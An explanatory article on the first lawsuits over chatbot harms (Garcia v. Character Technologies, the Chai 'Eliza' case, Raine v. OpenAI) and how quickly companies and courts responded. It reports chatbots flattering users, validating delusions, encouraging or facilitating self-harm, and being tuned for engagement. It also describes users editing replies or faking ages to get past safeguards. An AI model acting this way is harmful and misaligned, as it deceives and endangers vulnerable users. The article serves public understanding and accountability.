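# The first chatbot-harm lawsuits and how fast AI harms get corrected

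## What the lawsuits allege and how the speed of correction can be measured

Since October 2024, families in the United States have sued the makers of AI chatbots over suicides, delusions and other psychological harm. An early suit, over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, was against Character.AI, an app on which users talk with invented characters. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. By 1 December 2026 OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs, endorsed suicidal thinking and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against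 OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is to blame for Raine's death.

Whether AI harms get corrected unusually fast depends on what counts as a correction and when the measurement starts. A comparison with tobacco suggests that they do. The chatbot companies changed their products within months of the first suits, and state legislatures soon passed laws, while tobacco litigation began in 1954 and reached a general settlement only in 1998.

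### Why a chatbot tends to agree

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). To answer a message, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is given the conversation so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Companies add filters and safety training, but the basic process doesn't check whether the reply is true or whether the reader is well. Because the conversation is the input, after a long exchange about a conspiracy the model is continuing a text in which the conspiracy is real.

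A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three stages. Developers pre-train the model on general text, then fine-tune it on curated pairs of instructions and responses (supervised fine-tuning), then steer it towards replies that human raters liked better (preference alignment). Researchers have mostly blamed preference alignment for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when the reply is false or harmful. Their explanation is that people enjoy agreement and rate it highly, so the model learns to agree.

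Yang and colleagues checked this on three families of open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on every copy. After fine-tuning but before preference alignment, the models showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after alignment. Preference alignment raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also narrows the older explanation. Raters did favour validating replies somewhat, but ties were common, and the biggest margins often occurred where agreement was the right response. The models Yang and colleagues tested are small, and their results cannot show what happened inside ChatGPT. The results still matter for blame, because developers choose the fine-tuning data, and a fault that enters there is harder to attribute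 to users' preferences.

Sycophancy is common. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 11 models that protected the user's self-image more than human advisers did, by 45 percentage points on average. In 48% of cases, the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user had taken.

Commercial aims can push the same way. The clearest account is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), which describes how Chai Research got users to talk to its chatbots for longer. The company's app offers companion chatbots, which hold open-ended, personal conversations and can act as a friend, partner or confidant. The researchers took 50 million partial conversations from the app and, in the simplest version, labelled a reply as engaging if the user wrote back. They then trained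 a second model, called a reward model, to predict that label. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In live tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations grew by up to 70% and the share of users who kept coming back rose by more than 30%. Other versions used star ratings, or whether the user had asked for a different reply. None of the labels recorded whether a longer conversation benefited the user.

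Chai was open about this, but we cannot assume that OpenAI or Character.AI did the same. Chatbot companies often say they do not optimise for time spent.

For most users, an agreeable chatbot is at worst a poor adviser, but it is more dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve users' well-being, attributes this danger to chatbots endorsing users' beliefs when they should only reassure them. A frightened person who believes that strangers are following them may need to hear that the fear sounds awful, but not that the strangers are real. In the cases the paper draws on, users voiced doubt about what was happening to them, but the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation until they took ordinary supportive language as further evidence for it.

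*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers had a language model label each message against a list of 28 behaviours and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they otherwise did. The researchers also read every message that the model had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

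These people came forward because something had gone wrong, so the percentages can't be applied to ordinary users. The direction of causation also can't be determined from the logs, since a user already in trouble may talk for longer and draw stranger replies. Still, the pattern closely resembles what the complaints describe.

### The legal claims and the defences

Most of the deaths have led to wrongful death suits, civil suits in which relatives seek damages for a death they say was another party's fault. Lawyers in these suits plead several separate theories of fault. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a briefing by the law firm McGuireWoods, explains these theories using *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 23-year-old man filed in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025.

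Two of the Shamblins' claims fall under product liability law, which holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. A design defect claim alleges that a product's design makes it unreasonably dangerous. The Shamblins argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and also that its risks outweighed its benefits when OpenAI could have built something safer, such as a chatbot that ends conversations about self-harm or connects the user to real help. A failure to warn claim alleges that the maker did not tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about, in this case psychological dependency. A company's own statements about its product matter a good deal to such a claim. OpenAI wrote in a report quoted by PolitiFact that users "might form social relationships with the AI, reducing their need for human interaction".

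In their strict form, these claims do not require proof that the company was careless. The Shamblins also allege negligence, which requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care. They argue that OpenAI held extensive data about their son's suicidal thinking while ChatGPT went on validating it. On any of these theories, the family must also prove causation, which is hard in a suicide because the person was often in distress before using the chatbot.

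This is why it matters whether a chatbot is a product. Strict product liability covers products but not services, and OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service". If a court accepts that description, plaintiffs lose the easier route, which doesn't require them to show carelessness. They could still sue for negligence, which doesn't depend on there being a product, so the National Law Review goes too far in arguing that the description would be dispositive. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, even though the court had been unwilling to extend product liability to social media, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains.

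No court has resolved whether a chatbot is a product, and lawyers disagree even about the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Setzer's mother brought in federal court in Florida. The National Law Review reads the May 2025 ruling as treating the chatbot as a product, at least for claims about specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reads it as leaving the question open. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, the judge refused to dismiss the design defect claim and rejected the argument that product liability can never apply to software. All three accounts agree that the claim could go forward, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits. In October 2026 OpenAI was still arguing in another Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI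 Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Two further defences would protect a company even if its chatbot contributed to a death. The first is Section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. It suits a forum or video site but fits a chatbot awkwardly, because the company's own system composes the replies. Plaintiffs also argue that they are suing over design (human-like manner, persistent memory, features that prolong use) rather than any particular content. Judges have shown some sympathy for that argument in social media cases. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's suit over TikTok's allegedly addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

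The other defence is the First Amendment. If a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, a court cannot easily make a company pay for what the output expressed. Plaintiffs answer that they are challenging conduct rather than speech. The same dispute has arisen in a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has told the court that free speech does not protect OpenAI.

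### Seven dates and two clocks

A lawsuit and a new safety feature are each one event in a longer sequence. Dating the same seven events for each harm makes the harms easier to compare.

| Event | What fixes the date |
|---|---|
| First harm | The earliest known death or injury that someone attributes to the product |
| Public knowledge | The first press report or public filing that describes the harm |
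| Lawsuit | The day a plaintiff files the complaint |
| Product change | The day the change reaches users, which may fall well after the announcement |
| Law | The day a statute takes effect, which may fall well after its passage |
| Compensation | The day of a settlement or a judgment for the plaintiff |
| Measured fall in harm | The first measurement that shows less harm than before |

A response time is the interval between a starting event and a response, so it means little unless one names both. Character.AI closed open-ended chat (free conversation with no set task or end point) to minors in November 2025, thirteen months after Setzer's mother sued and twenty-one months after he died. Both figures are correct, but counting from the lawsuit makes the company's response look faster.

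Each starting point has a weakness. The date of the first harm matters most to the people exposed, but it is the least certain because an earlier death may come to light years later. The date of a filing is exact, but counting from it leaves out everything that happened before a family found a lawyer. The date the harm became public is a reasonable starting point for judging how outsiders reacted, but it understates the delay of a company that knew sooner, and what a company knew often emerges only in litigation.

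The end of the interval has to be chosen just as carefully. If it is a product change for chatbot companies, which took months, but a settlement for tobacco companies, which took decades, that mismatch alone could account for much of the apparent difference in speed.

Only the last of the seven dates marks a correction, meaning a change that measurably reduces a harm. An announcement, a new feature, a statute or a payment may lead to a correction, but showing that it did requires comparing the rate of harm before and after. Those rates are hard to get for suicide because deaths are rare relative to the number of users and each has several causes. Researchers therefore tend to measure the chatbot's replies instead. *DelusionEval* (2026), for instance, tests current chatbots on conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals and compares the new replies with the ones those people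 originally received. It found that current chatbots still show behaviours characteristic of such spirals. Such a test can show whether replies have improved, but not how many people suffered less harm as a result.

### A small example: the Chai app in 2023

A case in Belgium had already shown the difference between a response and a correction a year and a half before the first American suit. On 28 March 2023 the newspaper La Libre published an interview with the widow of a man in his thirties, a health researcher and father of two, who had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza on the Chai app. The paper called the couple Pierre and Claire. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) reports that Pierre had become consumed by anxiety about the climate and had withdrawn from his family. La Libre read the logs and found that Eliza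 almost always went along with his reasoning and never contradicted him. When he raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would save the planet, the chatbot did not try to dissuade him.

Claire was convinced that he would have lived without the chatbot, and the psychiatrist he saw from time to time agreed. Others might disagree, given his history. His anxiety had begun about two years earlier. A year before his death, well before he met Eliza, Claire had urged him to go to an emergency room, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him. The press accounts don't mention any court considering whether he would have lived without the chatbot.

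By the time Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* summarised the interview, Chai's founder had told La Libre that users who expressed suicidal thoughts now received a message directing them to prevention services. William Beauchamp, a co-founder, told Vice that the team had "worked around the clock" from the moment it heard of the death. The response took days at most if measured from when the death became public, some weeks if measured from the death itself (Claire would not give the date), and about six weeks more if measured from Pierre's first conversation with Eliza.

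Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) reports that Beauchamp sent a screenshot in which a chatbot, asked about suicide, called it "pretty bad" and gave a hotline. When a Vice reporter then tested the app and explicitly asked for help with suicide, it still produced very harmful content about it. One reporter's test cannot show how often this happened, or whether it happened less than before, but it does show that the new text had not stopped the harmful replies it was meant to prevent. Neither Vice, Belga nor La Libre reported any count of harmful replies before and after the change, or any lawsuit or compensation, so most of the later dates for Chai in the table are blank.

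The feature also targeted only part of the problem. It shows a hotline message when a user mentions suicide, but the logs La Libre reviewed showed the chatbot agreeing with Pierre for six weeks. Beauchamp described the new feature as text beneath a reply and mentioned no change in how the app chose its replies. He and his co-founder Thomas Rialan also co-wrote the paper on rewarding replies that keep users talking, which appeared that same month. Nobody has shown that the version Pierre used ranked its replies that way, but Rialan told Vice that the company itself had worked to make the model "more emotional, fun and engaging."

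## Garcia v. Character Technologies and the end of open-ended chat for minors

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023. Most of what the public knows about the next ten months comes from his mother's amended complaint. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), her order on whether the case could proceed. Conway had to take the allegations as true at that stage, and no jury heard them.

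Users of Character.AI can talk with ready-made characters or create their own by writing a name and a description. Setzer tried several, including a teacher and a supposed "licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy), but he mostly talked with chatbots imitating characters from the *Game of Thrones* franchise. Some of these conversations became romantic and sexual, and the chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen asked him to stay faithful to her. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without her. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version, spent more time alone in his bedroom and quit the junior varsity basketball team.

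His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He found it five days later and asked the Daenerys chatbot what it would say if he came home right then. The chatbot asked him to come, and he died that day.

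A defence lawyer would have pointed to the diagnosis and the confiscated phone. The family's lawyers would have answered that the therapist didn't know about the most likely cause, the boy's use of the app, and that his decline began after he started using it.

### Why Google and the founders were defendants

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, sued on 22 October 2024, according to Law360's docket page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), names the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent Alphabet as defendants. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) gives its length as 126 pages. Tech Justice Law, which represented the family with the Social Media Victims Law Center, lists the claims as wrongful death, strict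 product liability for design defect and failure to warn, negligence, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and deceptive trade practices.

Garcia's central allegation was that the company deliberately made its chatbots seem human. The characters stuttered and said "Uhm". An ellipsis appeared beside a character's name as if someone were typing, and many characters insisted, when asked, that they were real people. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over.

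Google became part of the suit because of how Character Technologies began. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, and in 2021 they wanted to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had already warned that users would read too much meaning into a model's text. The two engineers left that November and founded Character Technologies, which put its chatbots on the web about a year later. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing and specialised chips in exchange for a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares). On 2 August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the company's model and rehired both founders.

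Garcia alleged that the founders set up the company to get around Google's safety rules, then went back to Google and left "a shell of a company" behind. Google's spokesperson replied that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google did not create, design or manage the app, according to a news report from the Free Speech Center. Google was the defendant best able to pay a large judgment.

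### Judge Conway's ruling

All the defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. On 20 May 2025 she signed an order that let most of it go forward, and the court filed the order the next day. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they plausibly amount to a legal wrong, without weighing evidence.

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the chatbots' output. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a sales restriction on its customers' behalf. The company still had to show that the output was speech, and it had relied on comparisons with video game characters and social media. Courts have protected both, but Conway wanted to know how a chatbot resembles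 them. Courts protected video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music, and the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model do the same.

Conway then turned to a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett considered companies that use AI to moderate posts. Software that applies a company's rule to remove certain views carries out a human choice, but Barrett wondered whether any human has made an expressive choice when the company asks a language model to decide what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second case, and said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

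She did not hold that the output isn't speech, although people sometimes describe the ruling that way. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory". *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that she got it wrong. The critics have a point, because Barrett was asking about a company's rights as a speaker, whereas Character Technologies was relying on the rights of listeners, and a person may have an interest in reading a text whoever or whatever produced it. Still, the company lost at this stage partly because its lawyers hadn't developed their comparisons, and another defendant could argue the point better.

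Conway was more definite about whether the app is a product. Florida's strict liability rule covers defective products but doesn't define "product," and courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. Among the other app cases she looked at was a Florida suit by a man hit by a Lyft driver, who claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because his complaint wasn't about any idea the app expressed. Conway sorted Garcia's allegations in the same way, treating the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content, and the lack of age checks, the missing tools for reporting problems, the human mannerisms and the inability to filter out indecent material as design. She concluded that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

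This wording explains why lawyers disagree about the case. Conway called the app a product, but only for some of the claims and only on assumed facts. Her distinction between design and expression would also have been hard to apply at trial. A chatbot's human manner consists largely of the words it produces, so the feature that Garcia complained about most is both. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A defendant could answer that nearly any harmful content is possible only because of some design choice, so her reasoning would leave little of the rule that ideas are not products.

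Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but Conway found two ways it might still be liable. The first was as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if it substantially participates in integrating its component into a product, and that integration makes the product defective and causes the harm. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. This argument would have failed if she had claimed only that Character Technologies used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public.

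The other route was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. For knowledge, Conway relied on the allegation that Google's researchers had studied the dangers of its models. For help, she distinguished Google from Twitter, which a 2023 Supreme Court decision had protected, because Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs while Twitter's were open to everyone. The argument for knowledge looks weaker, because research into the risks of LaMDA shows what Google knew about its own model, and Garcia would still have needed to prove that Google knew the same about a different company's app.

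Conway's decisions on the other contested claims were mostly in Garcia's favour:

| Claim | Result | Conway's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Continues | The defendants did not have custody of Setzer, which is the usual basis for a duty to prevent suicide, but by releasing the app they created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Failure to warn | Continues | Garcia says she would have stopped her son from using the app had she known of its dangers |
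| Breach of a Florida law on simulating sexual activity online with minors | Continues | Neither side had argued the point in enough detail |
| Deceptive trade practices | Continues | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people, and Setzer allegedly believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Continues | The defendants allegedly received his subscription fees and personal data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact, and the conduct was aimed at Setzer, not at his mother, who was not present |

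Conway left open whether the court had power over the two founders, who do not live in Florida. Garcia's lawyers conceded that it did not under the ordinary rules, but argued that the founders and the company were effectively one. Conway gave the lawyers 90 days to gather evidence for that argument, after which the founders could raise their objection again. Garcia had already agreed to drop Alphabet from the suit.

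The ruling settled less than the coverage suggested. It allowed Garcia to collect evidence, but she still had to prove her claims, including that the app caused her son's death. Other courts do not have to follow the opinion, though lawyers in later cases can cite it. No higher court had to review its reasoning on speech because, as FIRE notes, a defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case.

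### The families in Texas, Colorado and New York

By then Character.AI already faced a second suit, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), which two families had filed in federal court in Texas on 9 December 2024 on behalf of two children, J.F. and B.R. They sued the same defendants for strict liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. According to The Jordan Times, they alleged that a 17-year-old autistic boy had suffered a mental health crisis after using the app, and that a chatbot had encouraged a teenager to kill his parents for limiting his screen time. Nobody had died, so the suit brought a wider range of harms to court than Garcia's had.

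In September 2025 more families sued in Colorado and New York. One of the Colorado suits concerned Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide in November 2023. Her parents alleged that she told a Character.AI chatbot about her suicidal thoughts and that it kept talking with her without directing her to help. Setzer was still using the app when she died, more than three months before his own death. But the public did not learn of her parents' complaint against the company until almost a year after Garcia sued.

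Peralta's case moves the date of the first known death back from February 2024 to November 2023. Character Technologies may not have learned that she had died until her family came forward. But if the complaint is right, the company could have known that she was writing about suicide, because her messages passed through its own system in 2023, a year before it announced a pop-up for such messages.

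The New York complaint alleges that a girl it calls Nina attempted suicide after her mother, who had read about Setzer, blocked her access to the app. Setzer had also just lost access to his phone. Two cases cannot establish that sudden loss of access is dangerous, especially since parents are most likely to intervene when a child is already doing badly. But they give a company that wants to remove a companion chatbot some reason to do it gradually.

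### The settlement

On 7 January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle Garcia's suit and the four brought by the families in Texas, Colorado and New York. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or, for good cause, reopen it. The parties did not disclose how much the families received, how the two companies divided the cost, or whether either company promised to change anything.

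Because the case settled, no jury considered whether the app contributed to Setzer's death, and no appeals court considered whether a chatbot's output is speech or how far its design counts as a product. The theories about Google's role were never tested against evidence. The public also lost the chance to see internal documents and hear executives testify at trial, which is often how people find out when a company first knew of a danger. A family that sues another chatbot company can cite Conway's order, but it still has to prove its own case from the beginning.

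We also can't infer much about fault from the companies' decision to settle. A defendant might settle because it expects to lose at trial, or just to avoid the legal costs and publicity of fighting a weak case. The timing fits either explanation, because Character Technologies had already ended open-ended chat for minors and no longer had that part of its business to defend.

### From a pop-up to a ban

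The company had changed its product several times before that. On 23 October 2024, the day after Garcia filed, it published condolences and pointed users to a list of new safety features. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line when the system detected keywords about suicide or self-harm. The company also said it would get better at removing inappropriate content, especially in conversations with minors.

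Such a pop-up would have addressed the failure that Peralta's parents describe. It might also have appeared in Setzer's earlier conversations, since Garcia's complaint includes characters' remarks about suicide. It would probably not have appeared in his last exchange, because in the lines Conway quotes, he and the chatbot wrote only about love and coming home.

*Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* (2024) dates the next changes to 12 December 2024, three days after the Texas suit. The company introduced a separate model for users under 18, with stricter filters and more conservative replies. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* adds that teenagers could no longer edit a chatbot's replies, which some had done to get around the limits on suggestive content. Users would also get a reminder after an hour on the app.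 For early 2025, the company promised parental controls that would report how long children spent on the app and which characters they talked with most. These reports became available in March 2025 and did not include the conversations themselves.

All of these measures relied on users to give their real age. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that users could easily enter a fake date of birth. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 got the adult model. The parental reports also depended on the teenager's cooperation.

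The measures also still let teenagers talk for hours with a character that remembered the conversation and replied as a friend or partner would. Garcia had sued over this as much as over obscene or dangerous replies. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025, she was still objecting to chatbots with "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025).

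On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit minors to two hours of chat a day, and lower that limit as the ban approached (Fortune, 2025). It would also introduce age assurance, which means checking or estimating whether a user is a minor, and build a different version of the app where teenagers could make videos, stories and streams with characters. About 10% of the app's 20 million users were minors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company closed only open-ended chat to them, though that article describes them as leaving the app.

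To explain the decision, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Its earlier changes had all been meant to make replies safer, but it now accepted that safer replies might not be enough. This concern is close to Garcia's argument that the danger lay in the design.

Character Technologies did not present the ban as a response to Garcia's suit. Futurism noted that the announcement mentioned no lawsuits and cited no safety research by the company. In a Mashable interview that CCStartup republished, chief executive Karandeep Anand denied that the company was reacting to specific safety concerns. He called the ban "the right thing to do" given how little anyone knew about the long-term effects on teenagers. He also mentioned that OpenAI had acknowledged, after the death of a teenage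 user, that long conversations can become unpredictable.

We should be sceptical of this account, although there is no direct evidence against it. A company with several wrongful death suits pending has good reason not to say that its product was dangerous. The Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots the month before the ban, and two senators had announced a proposal on the subject the day before it. These pressures came so close together that we can't tell from the dates how much Garcia's suit contributed. The dates do suggest that a lawsuit alone was not enough, since the company kept open-ended chat for minors for more than a year after she filed and for six months after Conway's ruling.

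### How the ban has worked

Whether the ban works depends on how well the company can tell who is under 18. Lawyers raised this concern within a day of the announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that Garcia and several lawyers doubted the planned age checks, although Matthew Bergman, whose Social Media Victims Law Center had sued the company, credited it for acting.

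The company's system first estimates from account signals whether a user is an adult. If the estimate is inconclusive or indicates a minor, the user may have to prove their age. According to an undated guide from Internet Matters, a British online safety charity, someone who enters an age between 13 and 17 can open an account without any check but cannot use open-ended chat. To unlock it, the user must take a selfie and may have to provide further proof.

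According to PiunikaWeb (2025), age verification worked only in the United States on the day the ban took effect, and the company was still rolling it out there. The company gave no date for other countries. Some American adults were never asked to verify their age, probably because the system had already classed them as adults. It had also classed some adults as minors and gave them no way to prove their age with an ID. The company told them to contact customer support.

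Reports like these can't show how often the system mistakes minors for adults, which matters more for safety than wrongly blocking adults. Adults who lose access complain in public, but a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has every reason to keep quiet. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, also gives 25 November 2025 as the date when users under 18 lost open-ended chat. This confirms the rule but doesn't show how many Australian teenagers it stopped while age verification was unavailable outside the United States.

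The evidence from 2026 is thin. In October a newly unredacted version of Kentucky's suit against the company revealed several conversations in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users, some of them apparently children, to starve or harm themselves. The conversations took place in 2025, so they are better evidence about the earlier safeguards than about the ban. If the allegations are accurate, harmful replies continued after the company introduced the pop-up and the separate teenage model. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not. This is mildly encouraging about the replies, but one reporter's test does not show how many minors get past the age check.

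Nearly a year after the ban, the state officials responsible for enforcing consumer law did not regard the problem as solved. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 a coalition of attorneys general told a court that the company had "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". They wanted any sale of the company to address child safety and age checks. Their notice was a reservation of rights, not a finding that the ban had failed, and they had cases of their own to protect. None of these accounts says how many minors still use open-ended chat, which would settle whether the ban worked.

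The attorneys general were writing to a bankruptcy court because Character Technologies had filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or its sale. The company, once worth more than a billion dollars (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

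Character Technologies attributed its bankruptcy only partly to the lawsuits. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Running and developing chatbots for millions of people, most of whom pay nothing, is expensive even without lawsuits. The founders and dozens of employees had also left for Google before Garcia filed her complaint.

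The bankruptcy leaves the future of the ban uncertain, since a buyer would decide how to run the app, subject to the law and any court conditions. Disney had offered $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), but such a licence alone would not keep the app running. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it expected to complete a sale by the end of November or early December. If no bidder was willing to continue the platform, the company would shut it down, which would end open-ended chat for adults as well.

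## Raine v. OpenAI and the safety features added to ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, was 16 when he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. He wanted help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish, whereas Character.AI's users were looking for a companion. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that over the next seven months ChatGPT became his closest confidant and then helped him plan his suicide. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), quotes from the conversations they found on his phone after he died on 11 April 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility, and no jury has heard the evidence.

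At first Adam also asked about universities, current events and the rules for teenage drivers. In late autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and anxious, and that he had felt nothing when his dog and his grandmother died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more. In December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming. ChatGPT acknowledged how hard this was to share, then told him that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". His parents argue that a person would have been alarmed and would have urged him to get help.

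According to the complaint, ChatGPT began giving Adam information about suicide methods in January 2025, sometimes adding crisis resources before continuing. It allegedly still did so in March, after he showed it evidence of suicide attempts. An especially damaging allegation for OpenAI is that when Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to leave it.

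The Raines sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. The defendants are three OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors who allegedly cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The family wants damages and a court order requiring safeguards.

Four of the seven claims brought by Adam's parents allege a design defect and a failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence, so they would still have a case if the court decided that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says that under strict liability they argue, as the Shamblins later did, that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The fifth claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a business to change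 its conduct. The last two are a wrongful death claim, for what the parents lost, and a survival action, which continues the claim Adam could have brought had he lived.

### Flagged messages and loosened instructions

Besides the model that writes the replies, OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that score text for harmful content. The Raines allege that this monitoring repeatedly flagged Adam's messages for self-harm but triggered no response, and that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline. Fortune (2025) reported that they also accuse the company of putting continued engagement and session length ahead of his safety.

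This allegation could matter more than any single reply because it concerns what OpenAI knew. Garcia could argue only that warning signs had passed through Character.AI's system, whereas the Raines say that OpenAI's system detected them. OpenAI could answer that a score in a database doesn't count as knowledge if no employee saw it, and that a classifier running across hundreds of millions of users will also flag song lyrics, school essays and jokes. That would be a good reason not to act on one flag, but a weaker reason for ignoring months of flags on the same account.

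In the suit, the family's lawyers said ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, six times as often as he did, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. The count is less telling than it looks, because a message that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

The Raines argue that OpenAI could have intervened with technology it already had. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the company blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but allegedly chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. However, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a blog post published on the day of the suit, says the company's classifiers did block replies that broke the model's safety rules, with stronger protection for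 minors. Blocking a reply is a small step, though, because the user can write another message.

OpenAI went further when a user threatened someone else. Human reviewers read those conversations, could ban the account, and might call the police if the threat was imminent. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. That concern is reasonable, because people may stop confiding suicidal thoughts if doing so could bring the police to their home. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI had no step between a hotline message and a police visit, such as messaging a parent.

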